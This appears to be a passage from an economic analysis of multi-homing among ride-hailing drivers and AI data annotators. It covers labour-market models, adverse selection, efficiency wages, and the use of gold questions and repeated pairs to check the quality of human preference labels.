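Drivers are busy twice as much of the time and earn half as much per hour. The reason is similar to the one that made annotators' pay disappear in Bakos and Halaburda's model. When drivers single-home, a platform that pays more gets more drivers, and its riders wait less than its rival's. When drivers multi-home, the extra drivers serve both platforms, so waiting times are the same on both and a platform can win riders only by cutting its fare. Each cut also reduces drivers' pay, and some drivers leave. The cuts stop when just enough drivers remain to carry everyone, which in the example is half the original number.

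Riders also lose, because they save $30 on the fare but their congestion cost rises from $40 to $160. Yet a single driver who started using both apps while everyone else used one could earn up to $40 an hour instead of $20. Bernstein and colleagues therefore conclude that individual drivers may want to multi-home even though all players are worse off when all drivers do it. They propose charging multi-homing drivers an extra commission, and in the example a little over $20 a ride would be enough to deter them.

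The model predicts a fall in pay only if single-homing drivers have idle time. If they are already busy all the time, pay is the same in both cases. The fall also depends on fares and wages moving together, which they may not do at a managed vendor that sets them separately. Riders can compare two apps in seconds, while a lab that changes vendors has to pay for another round of early batches. A small price cut would therefore win less business from labs than from riders, so vendors would have less reason to push pay down.

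Benjaafar, Xiao and Yang (2020), in *Do Workers and Customers Benefit from Competition Between On-Demand Service Platforms?*, get a similar result when they instead compare two competing platforms with a monopoly. Workers can be busier and earn less under competition when the pool of workers is large and customers moderately prefer one platform to the other. They name multi-homing by workers as one of the two forces behind this result.

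In the model in *Thickness and Competition in Ride-Sharing Markets* (Nikzad, 2017), however, adding workers raises everyone's wage when the market is thin and lowers it when the market is already well supplied. General annotation looks well supplied, since Prolific has a waiting list. A vendor with only six tax lawyers may be in a thin market, because it might not win a project until it can find twenty.

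### What drivers in New York did

In *Competing Platforms and Transport Equilibrium*, Rosaia (2024) measured waiting directly by querying two large platforms every few seconds for two months in 2019. The queries came from a dense grid of points across New York and recorded the position of every idle driver in an area that accounted for about 75 per cent of the city's ride-hailing trips. Drivers were carrying passengers only 53 per cent of the time. They often switched apps, but they were available on both at once for less than 5 per cent of their idle time. Most therefore multi-homed over a day or a week but single-homed at any given moment, a much weaker form of multi-homing than in the congestion models.

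Rosaia also simulated the stronger form, in which every idle driver can receive requests from both platforms. Traffic fell by 7.5 per cent and total welfare rose by $100 million a year. Riders received a large part of the gain through lower prices, and platforms' profits also rose. Drivers' net earnings could not rise, because new drivers enter in the simulation until those earnings return to their original level. A version without that assumption gave similar results, because drivers' estimated surplus was small initially.

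*Managing Multihoming Workers in the Gig Economy* (Allon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of switching. The researchers worked with a New York platform, used mostly by commuters sharing rides, that paid drivers a guaranteed hourly rate whether or not they had passengers. The platform announced the rates in advance, usually the evening before, and used GPS to confirm that idle drivers were following its directions. The data cover 45,208 work sessions by 2,875 drivers in July 2017, with average earnings of about $36 an hour.

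These records show when and where a driver's session began and ended, but not what the driver did next. The city's public trip records show every ride on every platform, but do not identify the drivers. Allon and colleagues connected the two with a model. In the model, a driver who is not in the middle of a ride chooses every 20 minutes whether to stay, switch to the largest competitor for the rest of the day, or go home. The choice depends on the guaranteed rate, the chance of getting a ride from the competitor at that place and time, the likely fare, the driver's cost of working, and how heavily the driver discounts later earnings.

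To estimate the discounting and the costs, they simulated when and where drivers left the platform, by hour and district, and trained a neural network to distinguish the simulated departures from the real ones. They then adjusted the model to make the network's task as hard as possible. In the best-fitting version, drivers value a dollar they could earn in two hours at 73 cents now, and one in four hours at 54 cents. Such a driver will leave during a slow half-hour even if staying would pay better over the day.

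An estimated 66.59 per cent of drivers switched to the competitor on most of the days they worked. About 42 per cent switched every day and 16 per cent never did. Switching was generally most common in the first hour after the guaranteed rate changed.

The two-thirds figure is an inference, because the platform's data don't show whether a driver left for a competitor or took a break. The model also leaves out fatigue that builds up over a shift. A driver who gets tired after six hours would look like one who cares little about later earnings, so the estimated impatience may be partly tiredness. The share was much lower in a 2021 survey of drivers for Gojek and Grab, two Southeast Asian platforms, where 12 per cent worked for both (Asian Management Insights, 2023). The two figures probably differ because both the places and the methods differ.

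Drivers who multi-home do not necessarily earn more. Zhuang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Platform-induced time-space trade-offs in ride-hailing*, used records from Suzhou, China, that identify individual drivers. Full-time drivers on several platforms did not earn more or work longer than full-time drivers on one. Many seemed to be using a second platform to get around the first one's cap on working hours. The comparison doesn't show how much any one driver gained from multi-homing, because drivers who were getting too little work on one app may have been the most likely to try another.

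### Simulated changes to pay and rules

Allon and colleagues used their model to predict how drivers would respond if the partner platform changed its terms. They first replaced the guaranteed rate with pay per ride, set to average the same amount. For example, if a driver gets a 20-minute ride in 60 per cent of 20-minute periods, a guarantee of $36 an hour is equivalent to $20 a ride.

Drivers on the equivalent per-ride rate worked 5.7 hours a day for the platform, instead of 7.4 under the guarantee. The platform had to pay 1.25 to 1.5 times as much to get the original hours back, and 2.5 to 3 times as much to keep the same share of drivers who never switched. Steady pay appeals to platforms because it keeps workers for less money. Drivers on the per-ride rate earned 30 per cent more per hour than those on the guarantee, and about the same per day.

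A bonus for working a full clock hour without a break made drivers stay longer and switch less. Making drivers wait 20 minutes before they could log off also lengthened their hours, but the share who multi-homed rose from almost 70 per cent to more than 80 per cent. Drivers who expected the wait left earlier, before demand fell. Neither policy made a statistically significant difference to daily earnings.

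The last simulation concerned New York's minimum pay rules, which from early 2019 required most large platforms to pay at least $17.22 per hour of work. The partner platform was exempt because it already paid by the hour.

| Platforms covered by the rules | Change in drivers' earnings | Change in idle time |
|---|---|---|
| Those that pay per ride (the actual policy) | −3.5 per cent | +2.1 per cent |
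| Those that guarantee hourly pay | +3 per cent | +3.3 per cent |
| All | −1.2 per cent | +7 per cent |

The minimum attracts more drivers, and under per-ride pay they all share the same rides. These figures assume that fares stay the same and that platforms do not limit the number of drivers, although platforms did start to limit it. The theoretical results in *Labor Welfare in On-Demand Service Platforms*, by Benjaafar, Ding and colleagues, are compatible with this. They find that a minimum nominal wage helps workers only if it is low enough, and that a minimum effective wage, which also reflects how much work they get, helps them more. Prolific's $8 minimum is nominal because it does not account for the wait between studies.

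### From rides to labels

Annotators have gaps in their work too, as Katya did when her rubric project stopped, and some report long unpaid waits. If annotators respond to gaps as the New York drivers seem to have done, a vendor that guarantees some hours each week could keep them for less than a vendor that pays only for finished tasks. The crowding argument should also apply to general annotators, because anyone with a computer can join the queue. If multi-homing made such work steadier, newcomers could take much of the benefit, as they do in Rosaia's simulation.

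Annotators cannot switch between vendors as quickly as drivers switch between apps. In the New York model, drivers change platforms freely, which is reasonable when both apps are on the phone and a ride is much the same on either. An annotator has to pass each vendor's tests and then learn the rules of each project. Suppose that takes six unpaid hours and the work pays $20 an hour. Counting the unpaid time, the annotator earns $16.67 an hour on a project with 30 hours of work, and only $10 on a project with six. A second vendor is therefore of little use for filling a quiet afternoon, but it can fill the weeks between projects, especially for someone who has already passed its tests. If several vendors accepted the same test result, annotation would be closer to Rosaia's shared pool of drivers.

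A ride-hailing platform loses a fare when a rider who cannot find a car takes the subway. A temporary shortage of annotators more often delays work than eliminates it, because most comparisons can wait until the next day. OpenAI's GPT-2 project, which had a 30-minute deadline, was an exception. Adding annotators also doesn't shorten a pickup distance, as adding drivers does. Labs gain from a larger pool mainly when they need a rare skill or language, or a great many people at once.

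The simulated incentives also rely on a direct check that the work was done, which annotation lacks. A ride-hailing platform can check whether the passenger reached the destination, and can use GPS to see whether an idle driver is where it sent them. It can therefore guarantee an hourly rate or pay a bonus for an unbroken hour without much risk of paying for nothing. Monitoring software like Katya's can record that an annotator was at the keyboard for the hour, but an annotator who picks the longer answer every time would also earn the bonus. A vendor that copied these incentives could get annotators to stay longer and switch less without learning any more about whether they read the responses.

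## Models of effort that the buyer cannot see

A vendor can end up with careless labels because it recruited people who would never read the responses, or because people who can judge well stopped trying when they noticed that nobody could tell. Economists call the first problem adverse selection, in which good sellers leave a market because buyers cannot tell them from bad ones, and the second moral hazard, in which a worker reduces effort that the payer cannot see. Working for several vendors affects both problems, because a good annotator can leave more easily and a careless one loses less if caught.

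### How careful annotators disappear

In *The Market for "Lemons"*, the best-known account of adverse selection, Akerlof (1970) supposed that used-car owners know how good their cars are, while buyers know only the average quality. Every car then sells at the same price, which is too low for owners of good cars, so they keep them. The average falls, buyers offer less, and the owners of the next-best cars withdraw too.

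In Akerlof's numerical example, car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and buyers value any car 50 per cent more than its owner does. At a price of p, owners offer only cars with a quality below p. The average quality of those cars is p/2, which is worth ¾p to a buyer, so nobody will pay p. As a result, no cars are sold at any price, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

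The same thing can happen to annotators. Suppose five people produce labels worth $10, $20, $30, $40 and $50 an hour to a lab, and each could earn 80 per cent of that amount elsewhere. The lab cannot tell them apart, so it offers everyone the average, $30. The best two can earn $32 and $40 elsewhere, so they decline. The lab then finds that the average has dropped to $20 and cuts its offer.

| Pay offered | Value of the work of those who accept | Average value |
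|---|---|---|
| $30 | $10, $20, $30 | $20 |
| $20 | $10, $20 | $15 |
| $15 | $10 | $10 |
| $10 | $10 | $10 |

Only the worst annotator is left. Each of the other four would have produced more for the lab than they now earn elsewhere, so they and the lab lose a combined $28 an hour.

Panos Ipeirotis, a computer scientist at New York University, applied Akerlof's argument to Mechanical Turk in 2010. As Giberson (2011) summarised it on the blog *Knowledge Problem*, workers had no public reputation, so pay reflected average effort. This pay was too low to keep good workers, and average quality fell as they left.

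This spiral depends on careful people having better alternatives. If all five annotators could earn only $8 elsewhere, an offer of $30 would keep every one of them. A careful lawyer who writes rubrics probably has a better-paid alternative in legal practice. For a general annotator, the alternative is often another vendor, which will pay more for careful work only if it can recognise it. Suppose only vendor A can. Careful annotators with accounts at both A and vendor B will take A's work whenever it is available. B will then get more of its labels from everyone else, so the quality of its labels will fall even though nobody has closed an account. Multi-homing speeds up adverse selection in this case, because moving a few hours to another vendor is easier than leaving.

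### What it is worth to know who is careful

Employers on Mechanical Turk could learn over time which workers were good, but they did not share what they learned. *Does lack of reputation help the crowdsourcing industry?* (Ipeirotis, 2011) examines who gained from this. Suppose a question has a right answer, which a typical worker gives 80 per cent of the time and a good worker 99 per cent. It takes a majority vote of 13 typical workers to match one good worker. At $1 an hour each, an employer who cannot recognise good workers pays $13 for what one of them could do alone.

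An established employer who knows the good workers can pay them $4 and save about 70 per cent. A new employer who also offers $4 will attract typical workers as well, so it still needs 13 people for each question, which now costs $52. A newcomer therefore cannot remove the established employer's cost advantage by paying more. Ipeirotis calls these raises "unrealistic and fictional", but the argument does not depend on their exact size.

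The good worker does the work of 13 people for the pay of four. Ipeirotis describes such workers as being in "golden cages", earning more than the crowd but much less than their work is worth. This is another source of monopsony power, since a worker whose skill is known to only one employer has no equally good offer elsewhere. If a second employer also learns how good she is, the two have to bid against each other, and her pay could rise from $4 towards $13. But she first has to spend another period on low pay while she proves herself to the second employer.

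The figure of 13 does not apply to preference labels, which often have no right answer. Careless annotators instead weaken the evidence by pulling the result towards an even split. If 60 per cent of careful people prefer the first response, but half of the annotators toss a coin, the share of labels favouring the first response falls to 55 per cent. This halves the margin over an even split, from 10 percentage points to 5, so the lab needs about four times as many labels to detect the preference with the same confidence. For that purpose, each label from a pool without coin-tossers is worth about four times as much.

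A vendor that can identify careful annotators is like the merchants in Akerlof's account, who can tell good cars from bad and earn up to the difference between what buyers would pay and what sellers would accept. An entry test helps only partly, because it shows that an annotator can judge well but not that she will still be reading both responses six weeks later.

### What a careless annotator stands to lose

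The usual threat against a careless worker is dismissal. Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, pointed out that this is no threat to someone who can find an equally good job at once. An employer who cannot watch effort closely therefore has to pay more than the worker could get elsewhere, so that losing the job would leave the worker worse off. Economists call this extra pay an efficiency wage.

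Suppose Ana works 20 hours a week for vendor A. If she always picks the longer answer instead of reading both, she saves effort that is worth $60 a week to her. Call this saving e. The vendor catches a careless week with probability q and dismisses her, after which she needs T weeks to replace the job. In each of those weeks she loses a surplus s, which is her pay minus the cost of careful effort and minus whatever she can earn in the meantime. Care is worthwhile if the expected loss is at least as large as the saving:

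q × T × s ≥ e, or s ≥ e/(qT)

If q is 0.1 and Ana needs 20 weeks to replace the job, the surplus has to be at least $30 a week, or $1.50 for each hour she works. If she needs only four weeks because she has already passed another vendor's tests, the surplus has to be at least $150 a week, or $7.50 an hour. These numbers are illustrative, but for any values, a vendor has to pay more for careful work when an annotator can replace the job faster.

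If A keeps paying a surplus of $30, a careless week now saves Ana $60 and costs her $12 on average. The vendor should expect her to skim unless it adds $6 an hour to her pay or uses statistical checks to catch half of careless weeks instead of a tenth.

Shapiro and Stiglitz's full condition also allows for jobs that end for other reasons:

w ≥ z + e + (e/q)(a + b + r)

Here w is pay, z is income while out of work, a is the chance of finding a new job in a given week, b is the chance that the job ends anyway, and r is the weekly rate at which the worker discounts the future. *Efficiency Wages*, a set of lecture slides (Acemoglu, 2024), gives the loss from dismissal as the weekly surplus, s, divided by r + b + a. The average wait for a new job, T, is 1/a, so when b and r are zero, the loss is sT and the condition is the same as in the simpler version.

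For annotators, b may be as important as T. A worker who expects a project to stop abruptly, as Katya's did, has little reason to protect her place on it. If a project has a 10 per cent chance of ending each week, the required surplus rises from $30 to $90 for someone who needs 20 weeks to find other work, and from $150 to $210 for someone who needs four. The annotator who can find work faster still requires a larger surplus, but it falls from five times the other's to a little over twice.

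The time it takes to replace a job depends on how many people are looking for one. Suppose 1,000 annotators share a market in which 10 per cent of jobs end each week and new ones replace them. If 900 people have work, 90 jobs open up each week for the 100 who do not, and the average wait is just over a week. If only 500 have work, 50 jobs open up each week for 500 people, and the average wait is ten weeks. With the same e and q, the required surplus is $600 in the busy market and $120 in the slack one. Prolific's long waiting list would have a similar effect on annotators who have no other account, because it would keep them out of work for longer.

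An account with vendor B weakens the threat of dismissal from A only if B can offer the annotator more hours. If B already gives Ana all the hours it can, dismissal from A costs her as much as it would cost an annotator who had never joined B. The number of accounts an annotator has is therefore a poor measure of how much they fear dismissal. Each vendor that hires quickly also weakens the threat for every other vendor, and has no reason to consider that effect.

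Shapiro and Stiglitz predict that employers who lose most from careless work will pay more than others, even when the workers are identical. By that reasoning, people who label a small "gold" set, like the one in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, should earn more than people who label ordinary pairs. But higher pay won't reduce carelessness if the vendor never detects it. *Accounting for Market Frictions and Power Asymmetries in Online Labor Markets* (Kingsley, Gray and Suri, 2015) notes that earlier research on crowdwork found no effect of pay on quality. The no-shirking condition would predict that result wherever q, the chance of detecting carelessness, is close to zero.

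A vendor could instead hold back money and return it only if the work proves careful. Shapiro and Stiglitz object that such performance bonds let the employer gain by claiming that a good worker was careless. Mechanical Turk had a version of this problem. *The Economics of Crowdsourcing* describes Amazon's allocation of decision rights as a way to encourage quality, but the right to refuse payment also let buyers reject good work and keep it. An annotator who expects this has less reason to take care, however large the payment.

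### One annotator, several payers

Dismissal is an all-or-nothing penalty, but many vendors also pay bonuses, and so compete for the same person's attention. *Principal-Agent Problem with Common Agency without Communication* (Mastrolia and Ren, 2017) uses the example of a beekeeper whom several growers pay to pollinate different crops. Each hive can be in only one field at a time. In the paper's model with two payers, the worker puts more effort into the more ambitious payer's project.

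In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) explain why this happens when a worker draws on a single stock of attention for every task. The worker moves attention between tasks until a little more of it would earn the same on each. Suppose Ana has 10 units of attention a day and vendors A and B each pay a bonus for measured quality, which rises with the square root of the attention she gives. If the bonuses are equal, she gives each vendor 5 units. If A doubles its bonus, she gives A 8 units and B 2, so B's labels get worse even though B has changed nothing.

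B can double its own bonus to win the attention back, but then both vendors pay twice as much for the attention they had at the start. This is because Ana's total is fixed in the example. If she can try harder overall, some of A's bonus buys new effort, but B still loses attention because Ana finds each further unit of effort more tiring. The diversion should be strongest for people who switch between vendors within a day. An annotator who works for A on weekdays and for B on Saturdays takes little effort away from A, except by having less time to rest.

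Similar trade-offs arise within a single job. For example, paying per task rewards speed over careful reading. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if a job is worthless without the part nobody can measure, the best simple contract pays a fixed wage with no bonus. They assume that people will do some work without an incentive, and a fixed wage leaves them willing to put that effort into whatever the employer asks.

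A fixed wage at A works less well if Ana can earn a bonus at B, because the attention she would have given A for no extra pay can now earn her money there. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the harder performance is to measure, the weaker the bonus should be and the more outside activities the employer should forbid. They cite Anderson and Schmittlein's research on electronics firms, where the difficulty of measuring individual sales was the best predictor of whether a firm employed its own salespeople or used independent agents. If the same holds for annotation, vendors will press hardest for single-homing on projects where careful judgement is hardest to verify.

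*Incentives in Common Agency* proposes contingent monitoring, a possible alternative to restricting outside work. The result of one task determines whether the payers look more closely at another. If the worker's risk aversion falls fast enough as income rises, this can make effort on one task increase the reward for effort on the others. The payers would have to coordinate their monitoring, which competing vendors may be unwilling to do.

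Some kinds of care benefit every payer. If Ana gets better at spotting invented facts, both lab P and lab Q get better labels. *Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) studies this situation, in which one hidden action affects several payers who set their incentives separately. With J equal payers, each weighs only 1/J of the gain from extra effort against the whole cost of encouraging it. Suppose each extra unit of care is worth $40 to the labs combined, and the incentive for the t-th unit costs $2t. Labs acting together would pay for 20 units, while two labs acting separately would stop at 10 and four would stop at 5.

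If the worker is indifferent to risk, this shortfall does not occur, and separate payers can do as well as cooperating ones. An annotator who depends on the income is probably not indifferent, so she will want extra pay to accept a bonus that depends on a noisy measure of quality. This makes incentives expensive even for a single buyer.

Bernheim and Whinston show that an intermediary can solve the problem if the payers deal only with it and it alone sets the worker's contract. A vendor that serves both P and Q could therefore do better than the labs could separately. The advantage weakens if Ana also works for P and Q through a rival vendor, because two parties again set her incentives. The model also assumes that all payers see the same outcome, whereas each vendor normally sees only the work she does for it.

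*Contracts with Cooperating Principals* (Bhaskar, Pyne and Saxena, 2026) comes closer to this case. In its model, a worker does a separate job for each payer, and the payers can pool the results and write one joint contract. Pooling helps because several results from the same person reveal more about her effort than one does. In some cases, pooling lets two identical payers multiply their combined profit by almost the number of actions open to the worker. A large enough group of identical payers can keep nearly all the value the work creates.

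Annotators might not welcome that. When a vendor can detect carelessness only occasionally, it has to leave annotators a surplus so that they lose something if dismissed. Vendors that pooled their results could get the same care with a smaller surplus. Bhaskar and colleagues leave for future work the case in which a worker has limited effort to divide between jobs, a limit that could matter a good deal for annotators.

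### Training that a rival can use

A vendor that trains annotators may end up paying for better labels at another vendor. Suppose vendor A can spend $200 teaching Ana to check legal citations, and the skill makes her work worth $20 more a week for 20 weeks, or $400 in total. If she works only for A and her pay stays the same, A gains $200. If she spends half her hours at vendor B, A only recovers its cost. If B notices the skill and bids for her, her pay may rise by the full $20 a week, and A loses its $200. If A expects this, it may not train her, even though the training is worth twice what it costs.

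Ana could train herself in unpaid hours, but she will do so only if vendors reward the skill afterwards. Akerlof made a similar point about schooling, arguing that an employer cannot profitably use a talent until a credible institution has certified it. He added that where buyers judge people by the average of their group, much of the return from training goes to the group. A lab does this when it judges a vendor by the average quality of its labels. One better-trained annotator then raises the value of the whole pool slightly but may not raise her own pay.

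A platform has more reason to train an annotator when rivals cannot see the skills she gains. If B cannot see what Ana has learned, A can keep paying her the old rate and recover the $200 it spent on training. A public certificate would raise her pay but weaken A's reason to train her, so someone else would have to cover the cost.

A lab that sends the same project to both vendors has more reason than either of them to pay for the hours workers spend learning its rules. Vendor A would normally be willing to teach Ana lab P's rules, because they are of no use on lab Q's projects. But if P also sends the project to vendor B, Ana can use at B what she learned at A. P benefits from her training wherever she works.

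### Why the freedom to leave can improve labels

So far, multi-homing has mostly increased what annotators give up by working carefully. That conclusion depends on holding pay, projects and reputations fixed, but each can change when annotators are free to leave.

Pay may rise, because vendors have to compete for an annotator's hours. In the example, cutting the time to replace a job from 20 weeks to four raised the required surplus by $6 an hour. If competition raised Ana's pay by that much, she would have as much reason to be careful as before. Such a raise is more plausible for a specialist whose skill two vendors recognise than for a general annotator.

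The freedom to leave also moves people out of badly run projects. Vague instructions make careful work harder, and a reviewer who rejects good answers makes it less rewarding. Suppose skimming saves $60 a week on a clear project and $120 on a confusing one. With q at 0.1 and 20 weeks to replace the job, the required surplus is $30 on the clear project and $60 on the confusing one. An annotator with a surplus of $40 will read carefully on the first and skim on the second. If she can move to the clear project, her labels improve without higher pay or more checking. But if moving is so easy that she can replace any job in four weeks, even the clear project requires a surplus of $150, and she will skim on both. A vendor can still learn from departures, which are easier to see than skimming.

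Reputation could change the result most. Suppose Ana earns a surplus of $30 a week from each of two vendors. If A catches her being careless and B never hears about it, she replaces the lost work in four weeks and her expected loss is $12, well below the $60 she saves. If B finds out and drops her too, and she needs 20 weeks to replace both jobs, her expected loss is $120, so the risk of losing her job at B gives her a reason to be careful at A. Ratings that annotators could carry between vendors would have this effect. Shapiro and Stiglitz add that a reputation disciplines people only if losing it costs them something, so it does less to discipline workers whom employers already rate as below average.

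### Evidence that could tell the effects apart

Simply comparing the error rates of single-homing and multi-homing annotators would reveal little about how multi-homing affects quality, because the rates could differ even if a second account didn't change how anyone works. Careful people may find it easier to pass several vendors' tests, which would make multi-homing look good for quality. People whom one vendor has stopped inviting may join others, which would make it look bad.

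A better test would follow the same people. A vendor could arrange immediate access to a second vendor for a randomly chosen half of its annotators, keep their pay and projects the same, and measure how carefully they work with checks they cannot recognise. The table lists this and other observations that would help.

| Observation | If a weaker threat of dismissal matters most | If the freedom to leave improves care |
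|---|---|---|
| Annotators get access to a second vendor, while pay and projects at the first stay the same | The same people make more errors at the first vendor, especially if the second has spare work | The same people make no more errors, and those on confusing projects leave |
| The first vendor may change its pay in response | Errors remain higher unless it also raises pay or checks more | Pay rises, and errors return to their earlier level or fall |
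| Annotators learn that other vendors will see their results | Little change, because they can still replace lost work quickly | Care improves, most of all among those with several vendors |
| A vendor rewrites confusing instructions | Annotators with other work still skim | Errors fall, and fewer people leave |

If workers divert attention from vendor A to vendor B when B announces a bonus without warning, errors at A should rise at once among people who work for both and stay the same among those who work only for A. A weaker threat of dismissal would not produce this pattern, because the bonus does not make the job at A easier to replace.

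Under adverse selection, by contrast, each annotator's error rate stays the same while the vendor's average error rate rises, because careful annotators work fewer hours for it. To find out whether higher pay attracts better annotators or makes existing ones try harder, a vendor could advertise a single rate and, after people accept, pay a random half of them more. Everyone would have responded to the same offer, so any difference in care between the two halves would come from effort.

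## Monitoring and bonus contracts for preference annotators

A bonus or a threat of dismissal makes annotators more careful only if the vendor can tell careful labels from careless ones. How well it can tell depends on how many labels it checks and how much it learns from each, and it usually learns very little from checking a preference label.

### Labels without an answer key

Helpsteer, a public collection of chatbot responses rated by people, includes a prompt about the history of the bed. Liu and colleagues use it as an example of a comparison where it is unclear which of the two responses is better. A supervisor who disagrees with an annotator's choice therefore cannot call it a mistake. The finished model's performance cannot show whether that choice was right either, because it reflects the labels of too many annotators.

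The researchers' model of an annotator has one number for quality, written η. On a share η of comparisons, the annotator reads carefully and answers as a randomly chosen careful person would. On the rest, the annotator tosses a coin. If a share p of careful people prefer the first response, the chance that this annotator chooses it is

ηp + (1 − η)/2

Suppose 80 per cent of careful people would choose the same response in each pair. A fully careful annotator then chooses the majority response 80 per cent of the time. An annotator who is careful on 70 per cent of items and picks at random on the rest chooses it 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 71 per cent, of the time, which is only nine percentage points lower.

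### How many labels an expert has to check

A vendor could flag any annotator whose score on a sample of checked items is too low. Suppose it is willing to flag 5 per cent of fully careful annotators by mistake, and wants to catch 90 per cent of those who are careful on only 70 per cent of items. The usual formula for the number of items is

n = [(1.645 × √(0.80 × 0.20) + 1.282 × √(0.71 × 0.29)) / (0.80 − 0.71)]² ≈ 190

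The figures 1.645 and 1.282 are the normal-distribution values for the 5 and 90 per cent targets. If the vendor checked only 50 items and kept the same false-alarm rate, it would catch the careless annotator 48 per cent of the time.

Even the estimate of 190 items is optimistic, because it assumes that the vendor knows which response most careful people would choose. Usually the vendor has only one expert's opinion. If the expert, like a careful annotator, chooses the majority answer 80 per cent of the time, a fully careful annotator agrees with the expert on 68 per cent of items, and one who is careful on 70 per cent of items agrees on about 63 per cent. Telling these two annotators apart takes about 660 items.

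Liu and colleagues also calculate a limit that applies to any way of using the checked items, even by a vendor that knows exactly how divided people are on each pair. The chance of passing a careless annotator plus the chance of failing a careful one is at least

½ × exp(−nD)

where D measures how different the two annotators' labels look on average. In the example D is 0.023, so with 50 items the two error rates must add up to at least 16 per cent. The best cut-off actually gives a total of about 45 per cent, so the real requirement can be well above the limit.

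They applied this limit to four public datasets. For PKU-SafeRLHF, Helpsteer and UltraFeedback, a vendor would need to check roughly 100 to 500 items to reduce errors to a reasonable level. For Skywork, far fewer would be enough because most of its pairs have a clear winner. An annotator might produce 1,000 labels a week, so a weekly assessment could mean an expert redoing several hundred of them. As the researchers point out, a company that can afford this could have the experts label the data in the first place, but it would then need a way to check the experts.

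These figures depend on estimates of how divided people are, because none of the datasets records votes from many people on each pair. The estimates come from reward models for PKU-SafeRLHF and Skywork, from GPT-4's scores for UltraFeedback, and from averaged human ratings for Helpsteer.

### Asking the same person twice

Liu and colleagues' alternative is a self-consistency check, in which the vendor gives an annotator some of the same comparisons twice. A coin-tosser gives the same answer both times on half of the repeated pairs. A careful annotator should do much better, even one whose tastes are unusual, because the check compares their answers only with each other. The chance that the two answers match is

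½ + η(1 − δ)/2

Here δ is the share of repeated pairs on which a careful annotator's second answer is no better than a guess. It allows for careful people who change their minds. If δ is 0.1, a fully careful annotator gives matching answers 95 per cent of the time, and one who is careful on 70 per cent of items does so 81.5 per cent of the time. About 40 repeated pairs are enough to distinguish these two annotators.

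The table compares the methods, using the same targets for false alarms and detection. It includes a gold question that 95 per cent of careful people answer correctly.

| Check | Score if fully careful | Score if careful on 70 per cent of items | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pair, majority answer known | 80% | 71% | About 190 |
| Ordinary pair, one expert's opinion | 68% | 63% | About 660 |
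| Repeated pair, δ = 0.1 | 95% | 81.5% | About 40 |
| Gold question | 95% | 81.5% | About 40 |

All four scores have the form (1 + cη)/2, where c measures how strongly the score responds to care. The value of c is 0.6 in the first row, 0.36 in the second and 0.9 in the last two. The smallest possible error in estimating η is proportional to 1/(c√n), so halving c increases the error as much as checking a quarter as many items. Repeated pairs do better than an expert whenever 1 − δ is greater than the expert's c, which in the example means whenever δ is below 0.64.

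The evidence for self-consistency checks comes from simulation. Liu and colleagues chose several values of δ and simulated 10,000 sets of repeated pairs for each case. The checks beat the limit for expert review over a wide range of sample sizes, with the greatest advantage on PKU-SafeRLHF, where people's preferences are often close to evenly split. But no annotator labelled anything twice, so the study doesn't show how large δ is in practice.

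The assumption that careless annotators choose at random has a more basic problem. An annotator who always picks the longer response would pass every self-consistency check. Swapping the two responses the second time would expose someone who always clicks on the left, but not someone who always picks the longer response. An annotator who remembers the first answer could also repeat it without reading again.

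The check can also fail annotators who are trying. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often answer without holding a real opinion, or form one on the spot from the way a question is put. They found that inconsistency in two datasets leaned in particular directions rather than being random. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts. A vendor that drops inconsistent annotators may therefore change which opinions it collects as well as how carefully people give them.

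### Gold questions

Preference comparisons have no answer key, so gold questions use comparisons on which nearly everyone agrees. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, give two criteria for choosing them. The answer must be close to certain, because an unexpected answer to a disputed pair does not show that the annotator was careless. The question must also resemble the ordinary ones, since annotators who can spot gold questions may work carefully only on those.

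The researchers suggest using a reward model to find candidate gold questions, keeping the pairs whose predicted preference probabilities are farthest from 50 per cent. Experts can then remove any doubtful ones. In tests on six preference datasets, the model was most reliable on the pairs where it was most confident. For most of the datasets, it matched the recorded preference on more than 90 per cent of the most confident tenth of pairs. The researchers recommend using a few tens to a hundred gold questions, because annotators who compare notes can more easily spot the recurring questions when the set is small.

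To test the second criterion, they recruited 90 people through Prolific and asked each to choose the safer response in nine pairs. Two pairs were gold questions. For 45 people, these looked like all the others. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added sentence telling them which response to select, a common attention check in surveys. Everyone received a base payment, and those who answered both gold questions correctly received a bonus of half that amount.

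| Type of gold question | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, if passed | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, if failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like an ordinary pair | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Contains an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Both types of question separated more accurate annotators from less accurate ones. The disguised type did so by a wider margin, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Each person answered only seven other pairs, so one answer was worth 14 percentage points, and the two margins differ by less than a third of an answer per person. A rough calculation puts the standard error of that difference at about five points.

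The experiment cannot show whether the bonus made people more careful, because both groups could earn it. It also did not test close comparisons, because the seven other pairs also needed fairly clear answers to be scored. An annotator could easily recognise an openly harmful response and still choose at random between two decent poems. Passing gold questions may therefore be weak evidence of label quality on close comparisons, where labels are hardest to check by other means.

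### One annotator, four vendors

Neither of these monitoring papers considers annotators who work for several vendors. Extending the model to them suggests that when an annotator splits the same amount of work among four vendors, each vendor has less evidence about that annotator than a sole vendor would.

Suppose Ana labels 2,000 pairs a month but is careful on only 70 per cent of them, and each vendor checks 10 per cent of the labels it receives against known majority answers. If she works for only one vendor, it checks 200 of her labels and has a 91 per cent chance of catching her. If she divides her time equally among four vendors, each checks 50 labels and has a 48 per cent chance of catching her.

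The chance that at least one of the four vendors flags her is still about 93 per cent, but if only one does, she loses only a quarter of her work. If each vendor allows 5 per cent false alarms, there is also a 19 per cent chance that at least one of the four will flag a fully careful annotator by mistake.

Working for four vendors instead of one weakens Ana's incentive to be careful. With one vendor, becoming careless raises her chance of failing the check by 86 percentage points, from 5 to 91 per cent. With four, it raises her chance of failing each vendor's check by only 43 points. A bonus for passing would have to be twice as large, relative to the work it covers, to give her the same incentive.

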